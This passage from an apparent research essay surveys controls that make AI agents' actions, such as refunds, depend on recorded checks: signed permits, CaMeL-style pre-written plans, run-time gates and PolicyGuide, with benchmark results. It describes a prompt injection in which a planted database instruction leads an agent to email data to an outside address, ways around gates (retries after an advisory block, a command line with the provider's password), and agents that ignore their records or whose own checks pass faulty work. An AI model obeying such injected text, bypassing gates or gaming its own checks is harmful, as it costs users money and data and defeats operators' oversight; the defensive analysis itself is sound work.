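def refund(charge_id, amount, permit):
    require(signature_is_valid(permit))   # only lookup() can sign
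    require(permit.charge == charge_id)   # this charge and no other
    require(permit.amount == amount)
    require(now() < permit.expires)
    require(use_once(permit))             # a second refund fails
    pay(charge_id, amount)
```

The agent can call `refund` at any time, but the call fails if the agent skipped the lookup, looked up the wrong charge or received a record marked "not duplicate". Like Basu's receipts, a permit carries a signature that the model can't forge, but it stops the payment instead of only exposing an invented lookup afterwards, as a receipt does.

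If this function is the only way to pay, every payment depended on the recorded check, regardless of the model's reasoning. The payment rate after "not duplicate", q, is zero, so Tian and Pearl's lower and upper bounds on the probability of necessity are both p/p = 1. An auditor can therefore know, without re-running anything, that none of the payments would have gone through if the recorded result had been "not duplicate".

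The permit proves nothing about the agent's own decision to call `refund`. Here are agents A and B again, both using the new tool:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a refund after "duplicate" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Attempts a refund after "not duplicate" | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| D for the attempt | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| D for the payment | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Agent B still ignores its records, and it would pay just as readily through a tool that didn't require a permit. The harness should therefore log refused calls. Each refund the agent attempts after reading "not duplicate" is direct evidence that the record didn't stop it, and because the call was refused, the shop loses no money.

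The guarantee depends on the details of the system. If `lookup` issued a permit whatever the record contained, the permit would prove only that the lookup ran. A mistake in the ledger produces a valid permit for a wrong refund, and the charge's status could change before the five minutes are up. An agent that also has a command line and the payment provider's password could bypass the function.

### Plans written before the data arrives

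CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, extends this idea from one tool to a whole task. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe a "privileged" model that reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never a tool's result, and writes a program to carry out the request. When untrusted text needs interpreting, the program passes it to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can check a policy before each tool call. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the labels on each function's output list its sources and permitted readers, so they resemble those in FIDES.

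For the refund, the privileged model might write:

```
record = lookup("C2")
if record.charge == "C2" and record.status == "duplicate" and record.eligible:
    refund("C2", record.amount)
else:
    reply("I can't refund this charge.")
```

The record determines which branch runs, but it can't add a third branch. If the memo field contains an order to pay someone else, the order has no effect, because the program has no step that would carry it out.

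The model wrote this program before the record arrived, so the record can influence the refund only through the program's variables. Because the refund is inside the `if`, a reader can see that it depends on the check. If the program looked up the record and then issued the refund unconditionally, the reader could see just as easily that the check was useless. An auditor can also run the program on an altered record without calling the privileged model again. Baya, a web agent that Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, similarly tests each program on simulated responses before running it on the live website.

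The program's text shows what a decision depended on more reliably than the labels do. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a criticism that CaMeL's interpreter can miss implicit flows, so a decision's label could omit the ledger even when the ledger controlled the decision.

Reading the program is also less helpful when a condition calls a model. If the program uses the quarantined model to decide whether a complaint "describes a duplicate", an auditor can see that the refund depends on the model's answer but can't tell what evidence determined that answer. Such conditions are common in some versions of CaMeL. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for AgentDojo's office-style tasks averaged 52 lines and 3.7 branches, 1.9 of which relied on a model. Plans for operating a whole computer averaged 213 lines and 39.7 branches, 24.2 of which relied on a model. Baya uses ordinary code wherever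 it can, and only 13 of its 627 programs contained a model call.

Software can also check a plan before it runs. *CaMeLoT* converts the program into a graph of possible steps and tests that graph against formal rules. An operator could use such a checker to require that every path to a refund includes a lookup of the charge being refunded.

### What a fixed plan costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the cost in systems where one agent delegates work to others. The table shows success on 112 industrial maintenance tasks:

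| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

With CaMeL in each agent, GPT-5.5 lost 5.4 points, which could be due to chance with this many tasks, but Fable 5 lost 21.4, which is too large a drop for that. CaMeL ran without any security policies, so blocked calls can't explain the losses. Most failures occurred because a tool result revealed the need for a step that the program lacked but an ordinary agent could have added.

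Multi-CaMeL fixes a weakness that appears when agents give each other instructions. In one test, an instruction planted in a database of job applicants didn't change the programs of the agent that read the database or the agent in charge. But the agent in charge included a summary of the data in its message to a third agent, whose privileged model treated the message as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the data to an outside address. Multi-CaMeL sends such data through a separate channel that the privileged model can't read. This separation also matters to an auditor, who can't tell from a program whether an action depended on the data if the data had already influenced how the model wrote the program.

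Some failures came from programs that accepted evidence about the wrong thing. When an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or period, and the program that had asked for the data used it anyway. In the refund program, the condition `record.charge == "C2"` guards against acting on a record of C1.

A fixed plan doesn't always lower success. On 581 web tasks, Baya succeeded 77.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary agent that had the same programming interfaces as well as a browser. Baya's lead ranged from 22.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. It probably helps that Baya can rewrite a failed program up to three times using restricted error messages. Each task took Baya about 327 seconds, 3.8 times as long as the ordinary agent, and cost $0.70, twice as much. Chow and colleagues also had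 to build an interface for each website by hand, which these figures don't include.

In one test, an earlier version of Baya wrote its plans in a fixed data format instead of Python. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average success rate across the four websites was 66.9% with the fixed format and 82.4% with Python. A restricted format might be easier to audit, but in this test Baya completed considerably fewer tasks with it.

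Neither system can handle a request whose steps come from the data. Chow and colleagues give the example of finding an email from the user's boss and doing whatever it says. They cite an analysis that found no such tasks in WebArena, the benchmark they used, but real requests are often less well defined than benchmark tasks. A fixed plan suits "Refund C2 if it's a duplicate" but may not suit "Sort out whatever is wrong with my bill", because the model would have to anticipate every possible problem before reading the bill.

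### Gates at the moment of action

A run-time gate leaves the agent free to choose its next step and checks only certain calls. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark. The airline's cancellation tool doesn't enforce the fare rules, so the agent has to apply them. With GPT-4o-mini, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

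Their gates are short programs that read the proposed call and the current database:

g(tool, arguments, database) → allow or reject

The gates don't call a model or change any data. If a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason instead of a result. Adding four gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that experiment.

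In one task, the user gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without them did so at most once in 16. The gate reads only the reservation, so the user's false information doesn't affect it.

Reddy and colleagues also audited five candidate gates, including the four they had used. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution avoided the blocked call too:

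| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Agent has read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage change follows the allowance rules | 42 | 2 |
| Basic economy rules | 18 | 15 |
| Passenger count stays the same | 9 | 9 |

Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by 2 points, but removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. Baggage changes did depend on the baggage gate's check, but 40 of that gate's 42 blocks stopped a call that the reference solution makes. The gate that requires the agent to read a record first doesn't test what the record contains.

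Blocking a wrong action also doesn't lead the agent to the right one. In another task, GPT-4o-mini kept trying actions that the gate blocked instead of finding a permitted plan, and it failed all five runs.

The system has to block the action itself until the check is complete. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin et al., 2026) studied banking agents that must verify a customer's identity before changing anything. In one design, code tracked the phase of the conversation and was supposed to send the agent back to verification if it reached the execution phase too early, but the code sometimes identified the phase incorrectly. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, this agent made a change before verification in 4.4% of tasks, compared with 4.3% for an agent with no such controls, and its success rate was 20.0%, compared with 46.2%.

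Lim and colleagues then removed the phases and blocked every state-changing call until a verification had succeeded. None of 467 calls went through before verification, but that follows from the design. It is more informative that the agent still succeeded in 49.0% of tasks. The cost per task rose from about $0.009 to $0.022. They ran this comparison on only one model and gave it exactly the policy documents it needed.

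*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a system that is meant to guide the agent before it proposes a forbidden change. The system turns a company's policy into a graph of steps. Before the agent answers each user message, a verifier model identifies which step the request has reached and gives the agent the next one.

In successful airline runs, 15.6% of the changes made under PolicyGuide still lacked a required lookup, compared with 25.4% for a plain agent and 32.5% for an agent whose guard checked only the proposed change. Like *Near-Miss*, this audit leaves out runs that ended in the wrong state. The published success rates imply only about 61 successful runs with PolicyGuide, 45 with the plain agent and 46 with the guard, so the gap between the plain agent's 25.4% and the guarded agent's 32.5% may be due to chance.

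A permit would have reduced the share of cases with a missing lookup to zero for any lookup it covered. PolicyGuide doesn't guarantee this because its gate is advisory. The gate blocks the first unauthorised change after a user message, then stops blocking changes until the next message. When Kang and colleagues forced ten immediate retries in each of 13 saved conversations, all 130 retries went through. The verifier can also misjudge whether a step is complete, because it is a language model.

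The guidance is more useful where the policy governs steps that don't change any data. In the benchmark's telecom tasks, the agent often has to diagnose a phone problem before asking the customer to change a setting. A gate that checks only the agent's own changes doesn't run at these steps. The plain agent succeeded in all four runs on 19.3% of telecom tasks, compared with 20.2% with the single-action guard and 61.4% with PolicyGuide. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect verifier can guarantee that an agent follows a procedure only if the verifier runs before every action that could be the first departure from it. PolicyGuide adds about $0.40 to the cost of an airline conversation and makes conversations more than five times as long.

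### What a gate leaves to the agent

A gate tests only the conditions that someone wrote down. Suppose the customer's bank has already reversed the duplicate charge, and a clerk has typed this into the record's notes. The status is still "duplicate", so the permit is valid and the gate allows the refund. An agent that considered the whole record would probably stop, but one that looks up the record only to get a permit would refund the customer a second time.

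To distinguish the two agents, an auditor would have to add the note to a test record and compare how often each attempts the refund. The permit already determines what happens after "not duplicate", so these experiments can focus on facts the gate doesn't cover. The checks in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) have a similar limit, because they test whether the system can carry out an action as written, validly and unambiguously, but not whether the intended change is correct.

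Some decisions can't be made by checking a field in a record. A customer might ask for a refund because a cake arrived the day after the wedding. A developer could add a field called "serious inconvenience", but if the agent fills it in, the gate would rely on the agent's own statement, which the agent could make without reading the record, just as it could tick a checklist.

Another model could make the judgement instead. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes gates that use a judge model for questions about the conversation. One gate checks whether the user requested a change or a tool error requires it, and flags the call only if the judge assigns "yes" a probability of 5% or less. That threshold lets doubtful calls through. Using a judge also makes the action depend on the judge's answer, so verifying that the action depends on the evidence would require altering the evidence and testing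 whether that answer changes.

Gates work best for actions that go through a single tool, with conditions that a program can test against records the agent can't edit:

| Action | What a gate can require | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a duplicate charge | A current record of this charge and amount | Whether other evidence contradicts the record |
| Delete a file | A completed backup of this exact version | Whether anyone still needs the file where it is |
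| Merge a code change | Passing tests on this exact version | Whether the tests cover what changed |
| Send a message | An approved recipient | Whether the message is true and appropriate |
| Give a goodwill refund | An amount below a fixed limit | Whether the customer's reason is good enough |

For a code change, it matters who wrote the tests. Luo and colleagues found that agents' own checks often pass faulty work, so a gate that accepts those checks would let many bad changes through. For goodwill refunds, the shop can limit the loss from each bad decision by requiring a person to approve any refund above a set amount.
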